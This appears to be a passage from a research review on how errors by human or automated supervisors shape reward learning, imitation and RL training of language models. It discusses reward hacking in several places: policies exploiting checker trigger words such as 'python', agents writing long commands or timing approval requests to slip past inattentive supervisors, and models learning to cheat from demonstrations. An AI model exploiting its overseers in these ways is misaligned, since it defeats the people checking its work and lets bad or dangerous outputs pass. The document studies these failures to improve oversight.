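A supervisor might mark each of a policy's attempts at a task as acceptable (1) or unacceptable (0). In reinforcement learning, training then makes the policy more likely to repeat attempts that scored well. Call the supervisor's wrongful acceptance rate *A* and the wrongful rejection rate *R*. A good attempt scores 1 − *R* on average, and a bad one scores *A*. The policy learns from the gap between these averages:

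J = (1 − *R*) − *A* = 1 − *A* − *R*

In statistics, J is called Youden's index. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers, explains why it matters. Training compares each mark with the average for attempts at the same task, which cancels any constant leniency and leaves a signal scaled by J. The same algebra applies when the checker is a person. In the table below, the rejection rates are assumptions, as are both rates in the first and last rows.

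| Supervisor | Wrongful acceptance | Wrongful rejection | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5% | 5% | 0.90 |
| Matches the HEART estimate for routine approvals | 11% | 1% | 0.88 |
| Approves dangerous commands as often as Anthropic's testers | 86% | 1% | 0.13 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Passes bad work more often than good | 60% | 50% | −0.10 |

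If 20 commands in 1,000 are dangerous, a supervisor who approves everything is right 98% of the time and teaches the policy nothing.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J does over the course of training. They analysed GRPO, an algorithm that has the policy answer the same question several times and compares the marks. In the simplest case, with *p* as the share of bad answers:

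rate of change of *p* = −η × (J ÷ σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the marks. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is positive, bad answers disappear. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if J is negative, bad answers come to dominate. A J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed but leads to the same end point.

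This is reassuring about random errors, but it holds only if the policy sometimes produces a good answer to reinforce and training lasts long enough to make up for the weaker signal. Many developers also add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Rad and colleagues show that the policy then settles where the penalty balances the learning signal, so a lower J makes the final policy worse as well as slowing learning.

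Two supervisors with the same J can also teach at different speeds, because σ depends on which errors they make. Suppose J is 0.3 and 87% of the policy's answers are bad. A strict supervisor rejects 70% of good answers and accepts no bad ones, while a lenient one accepts every good answer and 70% of bad ones. By the equation, the policy learns about 2.3 times as fast from the strict supervisor. Every answer the strict supervisor accepts is good, whereas most of the answers the lenient one accepts are bad. Once more than half of the policy's answers are good, it learns faster from the lenient supervisor. Rad and colleagues warn that wrongful acceptances are especially damaging, and their training runs, which began with a weak model, support this. For an agent that already behaves well most of the time, the equation suggests that random wrongful rejections would slow learning more than wrongful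 acceptances.

### Errors that the policy can trigger

J predicts the outcome only if the two error rates stay fixed. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that random errors meet this condition but systematic errors may not, because the policy can learn to trigger or avoid them.

A supervisor might judge perfectly except for accepting any report that contains a table of passed tests. If 2% of bad reports contain such a table, the wrongful acceptance rate is 2% and J is 0.98. This error is exploitable because a policy that learns the pattern can put a table in every report. The supervisor then accepts everything and J falls to 0, although the supervisor's judgement has not changed. A systematic wrongful rejection is usually less dangerous, because the policy can learn to avoid whatever triggers it and still has to do good work to be accepted.

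Egashira and colleagues predict how much harm an exploitable error will do from its "conditional advantage", which is how much better or worse than average the outputs containing the trigger really are. If the trigger tends to accompany good work, the policy learns to produce it, receives full reward and stops improving. If the trigger is common and accompanies bad work, training rewards the bad work and performance can collapse. If it accompanies bad work but is rare, it usually fades before it has much effect. Egashira and colleagues observed this pattern in training runs on arithmetic but did not prove it. Exploitable errors have no equation like Rad's, which Gupta and Joshi list as the field's largest gap.

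An average can also hide a local problem even without exploitation. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) makes this point about automatic code tests. Their J was well above zero overall, but the real bugs they wrongly accepted were clustered on particular tasks.

### Comparing two answers

Annotators often compare two answers instead of marking one. The standard way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score *r* and converts the difference into a probability that a person prefers the first:

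P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training a reward model means finding the scores that best fit the annotators' choices.

Suppose that each recorded choice has a probability ε of being the reverse of the right one, whatever the answers contain. The first answer then wins with probability

(1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(P − ½)

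Random errors therefore shrink every preference's distance from 50% by the factor 1 − 2ε, but reverse none of them while ε is below one half. This factor is J again, since both kinds of error now have the rate ε. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove the same result for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

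More data can make up for the weaker preferences. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, show that with a suitable correction the error in the learned policy is at most proportional to

1 ÷ (1 − 2ε) × √(*d* ÷ *n*)

where *n* is the number of comparisons and *d* the number of parameters to learn. Keeping this limit the same takes about 1.7 times as many comparisons at an error rate of 12%, and 25 times as many at 40%. The proof assumes a simple form of policy and a known error rate. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, reach a similar conclusion without the correction: if good and bad answers are easy to tell apart and data are plentiful, a model can rank new pairs almost perfectly until ε is close to one half.

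Random errors hide how bad the worst answers are. With ε at 12%, even an answer that nobody would deliberately choose wins 12% of its comparisons, so no answer can appear to lead another by more than 88 to 12. A true preference of 90% appears as 80%, which reduces the lead in score from 2.2 to 1.4, while a true preference of 99.9% appears as 88%, which reduces the lead from 6.9 to 2.0. The errors leave the ranking unchanged but make a disastrous answer look only poor. This matters if the policy has to weigh a small chance of disaster against a modest gain. Chowdhury and colleagues' correction would restore the true leads on average, if the developer knew ε.

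### The same 120 errors in two places

Suppose annotators make 1,000 comparisons, 200 of which are between a confident wrong answer and a hesitant right one. In both columns below, the annotators make 120 errors, an overall rate of 12%.

| | Errors spread at random | All errors among the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident wrong against hesitant right: choices for the right answer | 176 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
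| Other pairs: choices for the better answer | 704 of 800 | 800 of 800 |
| J over all 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| J among the 200 | 0.76 | −0.20 |

With random errors, the right answers win by about 176 to 24, and the policy learns to favor correct answers over confident ones. With concentrated errors, the right answers lose by 120 to 80. A reward model that fits these choices will score the confident wrong answer higher, so the policy learns to sound confident when it is uncertain.

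Collecting more data with the same concentration of errors would not help. With ten times as many comparisons, the 200 pairs would become 2,000, with 800 labeled correctly and 1,200 incorrectly, and the reward model would fit the wrong preference more precisely. The preference reverses once more than 100 of the original 120 errors fall among the 200 pairs, because the error rate in that group then exceeds one half.

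An overall error rate from seeded tests would not show whether errors were random or concentrated in the critical pairs. A proportional sample of 50 seeded tests would include about 10 critical pairs, and an analyst would expect about 6 errors in total either way. If errors were random, about one would fall in the critical pairs, and if they were concentrated, all 6 would. To detect this, the analyst has to suspect that confidence matters and count errors on the critical pairs separately.

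Some newer methods drop the assumption of a uniform error rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance of a reversed preference depend on the item. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, do the same for marks on single answers, with separate rates μ for good answers marked bad and ν for bad answers marked good:

chance of a good mark = (1 − μ − ν) × chance that the answer is good + ν

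The factor in brackets is J for a single item. μ and ν generally cannot be determined from noisy marks alone, so the method needs a small set of reliably marked answers, which seeded tests could supply. Its guarantee also requires μ + ν to be below 1 for every item. In the bluffing example the equivalent sum is 1.2, so the guarantee would not cover the pairs that cause the harm.

### Copying a demonstrator over a long task

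A policy that imitates a demonstrator faces a further problem, because each action affects which situations it faces next. Suppose the policy departs from the demonstrator's choice with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator encountered. One departure can take the policy somewhere the demonstrator never went, where it has no demonstrations to imitate and may keep making errors. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that the total loss over *T* steps can therefore grow with *T*²ε instead of *T*ε.

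For example, a policy might go wrong with probability 1% at each step and never recover. Over 10 steps, it would spend about 0.5 steps off course on average. Over 100 steps, it would spend about 37 steps off course, so a task 10 times as long would lead to about 70 times as many steps off course. If the policy could recover within one step, the average over 100 steps would be about 1.

The quadratic growth is a worst case. In DAgger, a remedy that Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell described in 2011, the partly trained policy acts and the demonstrator says what they would have done in the situations it reaches. Total error then grows roughly in proportion to the task's length, provided that a single error is easy to recover from. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that plain imitation can also achieve linear growth with a standard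 training objective, the logarithmic loss. If the total reward for the task has a fixed limit, the amount of data needed may not grow with the task's length. Their clearest results require that the policy be able to represent the demonstrator's behaviour, and that the demonstrator always do the same thing in the same situation, which people who make slips do not.

In these formulas, Ross and Bagnell's ε measures how often the policy fails to copy the demonstrator. An analyst should also be careful not to replace it with a human error probability, which measures how often the demonstrator fails at the task. A demonstrator who fumbles a glass and then recovers adds both an error and an example of how to correct it to the data. If a developer discards every demonstration that contains a fumble, the policy may copy the rest more accurately but not learn how to recover when it fumbles a glass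 itself.

### Blocking and taking over

If a developer trains on an intervening supervisor's decisions, a missed block both permits the harm and labels it safe.

Suppose a developer trains each new version of an agent to imitate whatever actions the supervisor approved. Each round of training would then multiply the odds of a dangerous action by *A* ÷ (1 − *R*), which is below 1 exactly when J is positive. If the agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous, a supervisor who misses 11% of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 1% of the others lets about 2 dangerous actions run. The share of dangerous actions then falls from 2% to about 0.2% in the next version. A supervisor who misses 86% lets about 17 run, and the share falls only to about 1.7%.

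This calculation assumes that all dangerous actions are equally easy to miss. Suppose instead that 18 of the 20 are obvious and the supervisor always blocks them, while 2 look harmless and the supervisor always approves them. The wrongful acceptance rate is 10%. After one round, the agent no longer attempts the obvious ones, and the supervisor approves all the dangerous actions that remain, so the rate rises to 100%. Even though the supervisor is as good as before, an error rate measured on one version of the agent does not apply to the next.

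Late takeovers create a similar problem. If an agent begins to go wrong at step 40 and the supervisor takes over at step 60, a developer who treats a lack of intervention as approval will label 20 bad steps as good. A timely takeover is especially valuable because it shows how to recover from a situation the agent created, which is the information DAgger collects from demonstrators. A missed takeover therefore adds bad labels and loses a useful demonstration.

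Wrongful blocks may be harder to correct afterwards than wrongful approvals, because nobody finds out that the blocked action would have been fine. A bad action that goes ahead may cause visible damage, and somebody can trace the damage back to the approval and change the label.

### Inferring what the demonstrator wanted

A developer can try to avoid copying a demonstrator's errors by inferring the demonstrator's goal and training a policy to pursue it. This approach, inverse reinforcement learning, needs a model of how a person's goals lead to actions. The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(β × value of the action). Under this model, people choose better actions more often, so serious errors are rarer than minor ones, and β sets how consistently people choose the better actions.

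Slips often break this rule. A person who confuses two neighbouring buttons may do so just as often when one of them deletes the database. If a demonstrator presses "delete" instead of "save" once in 100 attempts, a learner with β set to 1 will infer that saving is better by ln 99, or about 4.6 units, however much harm the deletion does. The learner therefore underestimates the harm of a disastrous deletion, as it does with random errors in comparisons.

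A supervisor's mistaken belief can mislead the learner about the goal itself. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), ten people played a game in which they tried to steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. A learner that assumed they were competent pilots could infer that the pad was closer to the middle than it was.

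Hong and colleagues asked how wrong the model of the demonstrator can be before the inferred goal becomes useless. Their first theorem shows that in any task with continuous actions, and for any set of demonstrations, there is a possible demonstrator who differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount and still leads the learner to a very wrong goal. The proof constructs this demonstrator by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions that appear in the data, which Hong and colleagues think is unlikely to happen in practice.

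Their second theorem limits the average error in the inferred goal to a constant times the error in the model of the person, averaged over the situations the person meets. It assumes strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if raising the reward for chocolate makes a person less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further never makes vanilla more attractive again. It also assumes that only one goal fits the data best. In simulations and with the ten players' data, better models of the person led to better inferences.

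The guarantee can still be very loose. One special case covers short-sighted demonstrators, who give future rewards less weight than the learner assumes. If each step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by 0.95 for the demonstrator and by 0.99 in the learner's model, with five possible actions and rewards of at most 1, the limit on the model's error is 800, which is too large to be useful.

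Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error as the numerical distance between two rewards. By that measure, a reward with small values is close to its exact opposite, even though the two rank all policies in reverse order. They also note that several goals usually fit the same behaviour, and that nobody has established when log-concavity should hold. They instead use a measure based on how rewards rank policies, and conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred goal.

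The two papers are compatible, because Skalse and Abate want a guarantee against every departure of a given size, while Hong and colleagues' guarantee covers well-behaved departures on average. An error probability cannot tell a developer which case applies, since it counts departures without describing them. Other work suggests that the description is worth having:

- *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that a learner who assumes perfect behaviour has no protection against a wrong model, while Boltzmann rationality tolerates many kinds of departure.
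- *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality can badly damage the inference. Identifying the right type of bias, such as short-sightedness, often recovers much of the loss even if its strength is wrong.
- *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a learned reward can work in new environments about as well as the demonstrator's own, if some reward close to the true one explains the behaviour. This covers a person who slightly misunderstands the objective.

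Human reliability analysis may therefore help more here by describing errors than by quantifying them. If an analyst finds that demonstrators misjudge gravity, the developer knows which model to use, which they could not learn from a crash rate of 30%.

Behaviour alone may not be enough to choose a model of how a person's goals produce it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites results showing that any fixed method of inferring goals from behaviour can fail badly if the link between the two could be anything. It also describes how to narrow the possibilities in practice, by watching people do tasks whose goals the developer already knows. Those tasks would show how demonstrators err, as seeded tests do for annotators.

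### From types of human error to types of data error

Slips, mistakes, violations and omissions correspond only loosely to random and systematic errors, because the effect of errors on training depends on how they relate to the content of the data.

| Human error | Usual effect on the data | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Random error | Slips become systematic if they are more common on long answers or between similar-looking options |
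| Mistake | Systematic error | If annotators hold different false beliefs, the majority may still be right on every item |
| Violation | Systematic error, for example when annotators paste in answers from the same chatbot | Clicking at random to meet a quota produces random errors |
| Omission | Wrongful acceptance, if silence counts as approval | A skipped item or a missing demonstration leaves a gap in the data, which J does not measure |

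The developer's choices can determine whether an annotator's errors are random or systematic. A tired annotator who favours the answer on the left makes random errors if the software shuffles the answers. If the software always puts the newer model's answer on the left, the same habit becomes a systematic preference for the newer model.

Inattention that is unrelated to content slows learning, but learning still goes in the right direction. If a supervisor reads 30% of commands and approves the rest unread, J is 30% of what it would be with full attention. If the supervisor instead approves long commands unread, J for those commands is zero, and an agent can learn to write long ones.

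Even a lapse that has nothing to do with the content of a request can become exploitable. If a supervisor is careless after five o'clock, the resulting errors are random as long as the agent does not control when its requests arrive. But an agent that can choose when to ask for approval could learn to ask in the evening.

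## Training experiments with deliberately added errors

Developers rarely know which labels in a real dataset are wrong, so they cannot easily tell how much harm the errors did. Experimenters therefore start with a supervisor that is always right, usually a computer program, and corrupt its judgements in a known way. They train one copy of a model on the correct judgements and other copies on corrupted ones, then compare how well each does the task.

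### Simulated teachers for simulated robots

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for learning from comparisons that follows this plan. A simulated teacher compares two short clips of a simulated robot, and the robot learns from the answers. In two of the four tasks the robot walks, on two legs in one and four in the other, and in the other two a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object to a target. The teacher has access to the true reward for each clip, so a perfect teacher always prefers the clip with the higher total. Five other teachers each differ from the perfect one in one way.

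| Teacher | How it answers | Nearest human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the better clip | A perfect annotator |
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of its answers at random | Slips |
| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley-Terry model, so it reverses close calls more often than clear ones | Misjudged close calls |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip | A systematic error |
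| Skip | Gives no answer if both clips are poor | Omissions |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the clips are about equally good | An annotator who may answer "no preference" |

Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, with ten runs in each condition. Both usually did fairly well with the perfect teacher and with the teachers that skipped questions or declared ties, but often did badly with the Mistake and Stochastic teachers, which gave wrong answers. On the four-legged walking task, skips and ties worked better than perfect answers. One possible reason is that forcing a choice between two nearly identical clips trains the reward model on a difference that barely exists.

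Each teacher answered a limited number of questions, at most 2,000 for the walking tasks, so the robots could not get extra comparisons to make up for randomly reversed answers. Lee and colleagues also tried treating every answer as 95% certain, which barely helped.

Skipping was harmless partly because this teacher skipped only pairs where both clips were poor. An annotator who skips the hardest pairs to judge could leave a more important gap. The myopic teacher puts about 65% of its weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step clip, but Lee and colleagues' summary doesn't class it as either good or bad.

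Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, adapted these teachers to a simpler kind of feedback. Each of 30 simulated users gave only 50 or 100 ratings, marking single clips of a walking robot as good or bad. The users had different preferences, such as a steady posture or low energy use. For each rating, the program picked one of B-Pref's five kinds of imperfection at random, which altered 16% of the ratings at a lower setting and 28% at a higher one. The paper's method sorts users with similar preferences into a few groups and trains one policy per group. It still mostly outperformed other methods at both settings.

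Because the ratings mix all five kinds, the experiment cannot show which does the most harm. The mixture is also less varied than it looks. The stochastic user rates a clip as good with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^−β(score − 0.5))

where the score lies between 0 and 1. At the lower setting β is 1, so even a perfect clip gets a bad rating 38% of the time. This user alone would account for about half of the altered ratings or more. Such errors suit a method that pools ratings, because random errors average out across a group. Pooling would not remove a false belief that the whole group shared.

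In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback, including demonstrations and corrections. They corrupted demonstrations by adding random noise to the recorded situations and actions. This resembles a shaky hand more than a bad habit such as braking late, which would push every demonstration in the same direction. Before adding noise to the corrections, they also kept only those that improved on the robot's attempt, whereas a person who takes over can do worse than the robot.

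### Teaching arithmetic with a faulty checker

None of these teachers makes errors that the robot could easily learn to exploit. Even the myopic teacher would be hard to exploit, because the robot does not know when a clip will end. Egashira and colleagues used a single task to compare random errors with errors that a policy could exploit. They trained language models to do sums with three to six numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program marked each answer right or wrong, and the training algorithm compared the marks of four answers to the same question.

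Sums suit this purpose because a program can mark them perfectly and the models had much room to improve. After 500 training steps, Egashira and colleagues had each model answer each of 500 new questions 16 times.

| Checker's error | Correct answers, Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | Correct answers, OLMo3 (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
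| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 20% of right answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common notation for formulas | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers that do not use it | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
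| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues describe three outcomes. With random errors or wrongful rejections, the policy learns more slowly but reaches a similar level, which they call delay. With lenient marking of near misses or the word "Certainly", it improves for a while and then plateaus. With the word "python", it collapses and ends up worse than before training. The pattern was the same in three repetitions and in a larger model with 32 billion parameters.

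"Delay" understates some of the losses. When the checker rejected half of OLMo's right answers at random, the model finished 13.5 points below the version trained with a perfect checker. More training might have closed the gap, but real projects also have to stop training at some point. Random rejections hurt OLMo more than random acceptances at the same rate, as Rad and colleagues' equation predicts for a policy that already gets most answers right. For Qwen, random acceptances hurt more, though only by two points.

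A plateau occurs when the scores no longer distinguish between the answers being compared. With the checker that accepted near misses, the wrongful acceptance rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. All four answers to a question then usually scored 1, so training did not favour the exact answer over the near misses.

Reducing the number of checker errors can even make the trained model worse. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, so that it accepted only those that were too high, or only those that were too low. The checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. The policy probably learned to err in the direction that the checker accepted. A supervisor who forgives optimistic estimates but not pessimistic ones might likewise do more harm than one who is lenient about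 both.

### Why one word stalled training and another ruined it

The models learned a whole way of answering that went with the word each checker looked for, although they could have satisfied either word-based checker by doing the sum properly and adding the word at the end. Answers that began with "Certainly!" then gave mostly correct working. Answers with "python" contained computer code for the sum, followed by an invented output. In one example, the code was right, but the model gave its output as about −33.05 when the correct total was 79.637.

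Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage. It is the average, over all answers that contain the trigger, of

(true mark − average true mark) ÷ standard deviation of the true marks

where the average and standard deviation cover the answers to the same question. If two of four answers are right, each right answer gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. A phrase that appears only in the right answers then has a conditional advantage of +1, and a phrase equally common in both has 0.

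They tested this measure on 51 three-word phrases, training OLMo afresh with each phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of answers containing it before training | Correct answers at the end | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% | To use the phrase at each addition, with correct working |
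| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% | To use the phrase along with correct working |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% | To answer correctly without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% | To repeat the instructions instead of answering |

The last two phrases, "let me verify" and "reason step by", were correlated with bad answers almost equally, but the first had no lasting effect and the second destroyed the model's ability to do arithmetic. They differed in how often the untrained model used them. If the four answers to a question are independent, "let me verify" would appear in at least one of them for about 22% of questions, and "reason step by" for about 42%. Early in training, the model also learns from ordinary right answers, which rarely contain either phrase, so a rare phrase can disappear before the model has learned that it earns full marks.

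The initial error rate would not have predicted the problem. A checker vulnerable to "reason step by" accepts about 13% to 15% of wrong answers at the start, so J, the gap between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, is at least 0.85. A checker that accepts half of all wrong answers at random has a J of 0.5, but OLMo still reached 87% with it.

These 51 runs do not establish the exact threshold. Egashira and colleagues chose phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of answers, so even their "rare" phrases were fairly common. They also limited these runs to 300 steps and four hours, and 18 stopped early.

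An analyst could apply the same measure to a person. If annotators seem to favour confident answers, the analyst could sample the model's answers, have experts mark them carefully, and check how many are confident and whether confidence is more common among the right answers or the wrong ones.

### Avoidable rejections, unreliable tricks and occasional perfect checks

A policy can still learn when a very high share of its correct answers are rejected, if it can find a way around the rejections. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, which at first meant almost every answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models' accuracy at arithmetic then recovered, but they had also learned odd habits that nobody wanted. If a supervisor rejects everything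 on some subject, and no change of style helps, the policy cannot learn that subject at all.

The damage also depends on how reliably a trick works. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" 80% of the time instead of always, training slowed greatly but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit the word, and learning was nearly normal. This is probably because a right answer always earns full marks, so giving right answers eventually earns more than a trick that works half the time. People seldom fall for the same trick every time, so a human weakness may be harder to exploit than the same weakness in a program.

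Egashira and colleagues also tried switching to a perfect checker at regular intervals. When they used it on one step in ten, runs that had plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the trigger survived, because the policy learned to combine it with correct work. The equivalent in a labelling project would be to have reliable experts judge between a tenth and a half of the training items.

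### What 58 studies of faulty checkers add

The review by Gupta and Joshi covers both natural and artificial errors, and concludes that an error's structure matters more than its rate. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the checker was a language model that favored answers opening with stock phrases. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs were "Thought Process:". By contrast, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that faulty code tests raised the training score without changing accuracy on new problems. The policy did not learn to exploit the faulty tests in 800 steps.

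A policy can also learn to cheat from demonstrations. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which models first imitated records of problem-solving, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six models then began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without the imitation stage, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their performance only levelled off. Few models were tested, but the results suggest that a few bad demonstrations can make cheating common enough for a supervisor's error to reinforce it later.

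Random errors usually did much less damage. Lv and colleagues reversed the marks for 40% of questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with correct marks. But Gupta and Joshi also collect several cases in which random errors lowered final performance:

- A Llama model in the same experiment collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the marks, although J was still 0.4.
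- Plesner and colleagues found that reversing the marks of all answers to a question, for up to 15% of questions, cost less than 2 points. Reversing 10% of individual marks cost 3.0 to 4.7 points.
- Rad and colleagues' code-writing model scored 20.8 with correct marks. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections and 14.6 when most were acceptances.
- El Mansouri and colleagues measured losses from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

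The last result partly reflects the training method. El Mansouri and colleagues used a fixed amount of training, penalised the policy for moving away from its starting point, and left out a common safeguard that limits the size of each update. Restoring the safeguard in a short test raised the score by about 6 points. Rad and colleagues' theory allows for a loss under these conditions. The Llama result is harder to explain, because the theory predicts slower learning there, not a collapse.

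Errors in training data can also harm a model's performance on other tasks. In work by Cai and colleagues, training a model on mathematics with uncorrected errors lowered its score on a test of science questions from 73.9% to 43.9%, a drop that a developer testing only mathematics would have missed.

Some errors are systematic, but the policy cannot exploit them. Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had produced, as might happen if an annotator made the same mistakes as the model. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

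### Reversed and shifted preferences

In most of these experiments the supervisor marks single answers, but annotators more often compare two. Im and Li tested their theory of reversed comparisons on a language model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it to recognise statements that express a particular attitude, and reversed between 0% and 50% of the preferences at random. The two attitudes were a desire to remove safety precautions and a willingness to make "acausal trades", which are deals between parties that cannot influence each other.

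The model stayed accurate at higher error rates for acausal trades than for safety precautions. Its internal representations of the two sides were over three times as far apart for acausal trades, so the right preference was easier to learn from noisy labels. A smaller model separated the two sides less well for both attitudes and was less robust to errors. The same human error probability can therefore do more harm on a subject where the model barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones. Two attitudes are too few to show which subjects those will be.

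Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, added errors to more detailed labels. Annotators had rated pairs of answers on a seven-point scale from −3 (the first is much worse) to +3 (the first is much better). The researchers moved labels up or down by one point in one set of runs, and replaced labels with a random point on the scale in another. They then measured how often the reward model picked the better answer in a standard set of pairs, where guessing would score about 50%.

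| Share of labels corrupted | Accuracy after one-point shifts | Accuracy after random replacement | Preferences reversed by random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% | 0% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 11% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 21% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% | 32% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% | 43% |

The last column follows from the seven-point scale. If the first answer is really better, three of the points reverse the preference, three preserve its direction and one makes it a tie. When every label is random, correct and reversed preferences are equally common, and the reward model learns nothing, as the theory predicts.

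One-point shifts seem harmless even when they affect every label. The scores rise and fall without a clear trend, so differences of two or three points probably mean little. The table therefore does not show that replacing 25% of labels at random did more harm than shifting 75% of them. On a second set of pairs, replacing 25% of labels at random made no difference.

### A shifted label and a trigger word

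The one-point shift that Afsharrad and colleagues call "systematic" is random by the usual definition, because a coin toss decides whether each label goes up or down, regardless of what the answers contain. It therefore does not contradict the finding that systematic errors can ruin training. The shift is also mild, because it can turn a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference, but never reverses a preference.

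An error that preserves the order of the answers can still be unsafe. The "python" checker never ranks a wrong answer above a right one, since it gives both full marks, but it rewards writing "python" more than honest working. At the start of training, honest working earned full marks about 20% of the time, while writing "python" earned them every time. A shift decided by a coin toss gives no habit this advantage, because the ups and downs cancel out over many labels.

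The two experiments also measured different things. Afsharrad and colleagues tested how the reward model ranked fixed pairs of answers. They did not train a policy that could find the reward model's weak points. Their results are compatible with those of Egashira and colleagues, but do not show that a consistent bias would be harmless.

A direct test would shift labels by one point in favour of whichever answer sounds more confident, then train a policy on the resulting reward model. The shift would not reverse any preference, and the reward model might still rank most pairs correctly. The arithmetic experiment suggests the policy would still learn to sound confident whether or not it was right.

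### Programs in place of people

These experiments show what happens if a supervisor errs in a particular way, not how often people do so. Most of the faulty supervisors are programs, which do not get tired or change their standards, while a person who saw "Certainly!" at the top of every answer might become suspicious. But people may also have subtler weaknesses than the ones experimenters think to add.

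The error rates are artificial too. B-Pref's teacher reverses 10% of its answers, and the other experiments often corrupt 20% to 50% of the labels, while HEART's base rate for a routine task is 2%. A low rate of random errors should cause only a small loss, but an analyst can't infer much from the initial rate of errors that a model can learn to exploit. The experiments therefore don't show whether a 2% weakness in a human supervisor is safe.

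The choice of models is another problem. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a model from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics. One Qwen model improved by 21.4 points on a mathematics test after training on random marks, compared with 29.1 points after training on correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse when trained on random marks. Researchers disagree about the reason, but the Qwen model may have seen the test before. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Results from a model that improves on random marks are unreliable evidence of how much human error training can tolerate.

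Gupta and Joshi also found no training experiments in which faulty checkers assessed long tasks done by AI agents. Evidence about supervisors who approve an agent's actions therefore has to come by analogy from experiments on math problems, short programs and simulated robots.

### The order of harm

Within these limits, the experiments support a rough ranking, from most to least harmful.

| Supervisor's error | Effect on the policy |
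|---|---|
| Accepts bad work with a feature that is already common and goes with bad work | Collapse, to 2% or less in the arithmetic experiment |
| Accepts bad work with a feature that is compatible with good work | Plateau, 16 to 43 points below a perfect supervisor in the arithmetic experiment |
| Reverses judgements at random, or repeats mistakes that the policy cannot exploit | Usually a delay or a loss of a few points, but occasionally a much larger loss |
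| Rejects good work with a feature that the policy can avoid | Usually a delay, sometimes with odd habits as a side effect |
| Declares ties, skips uninformative cases, or misjudges the strength of a preference at random | Little or no harm, and occasionally a benefit |

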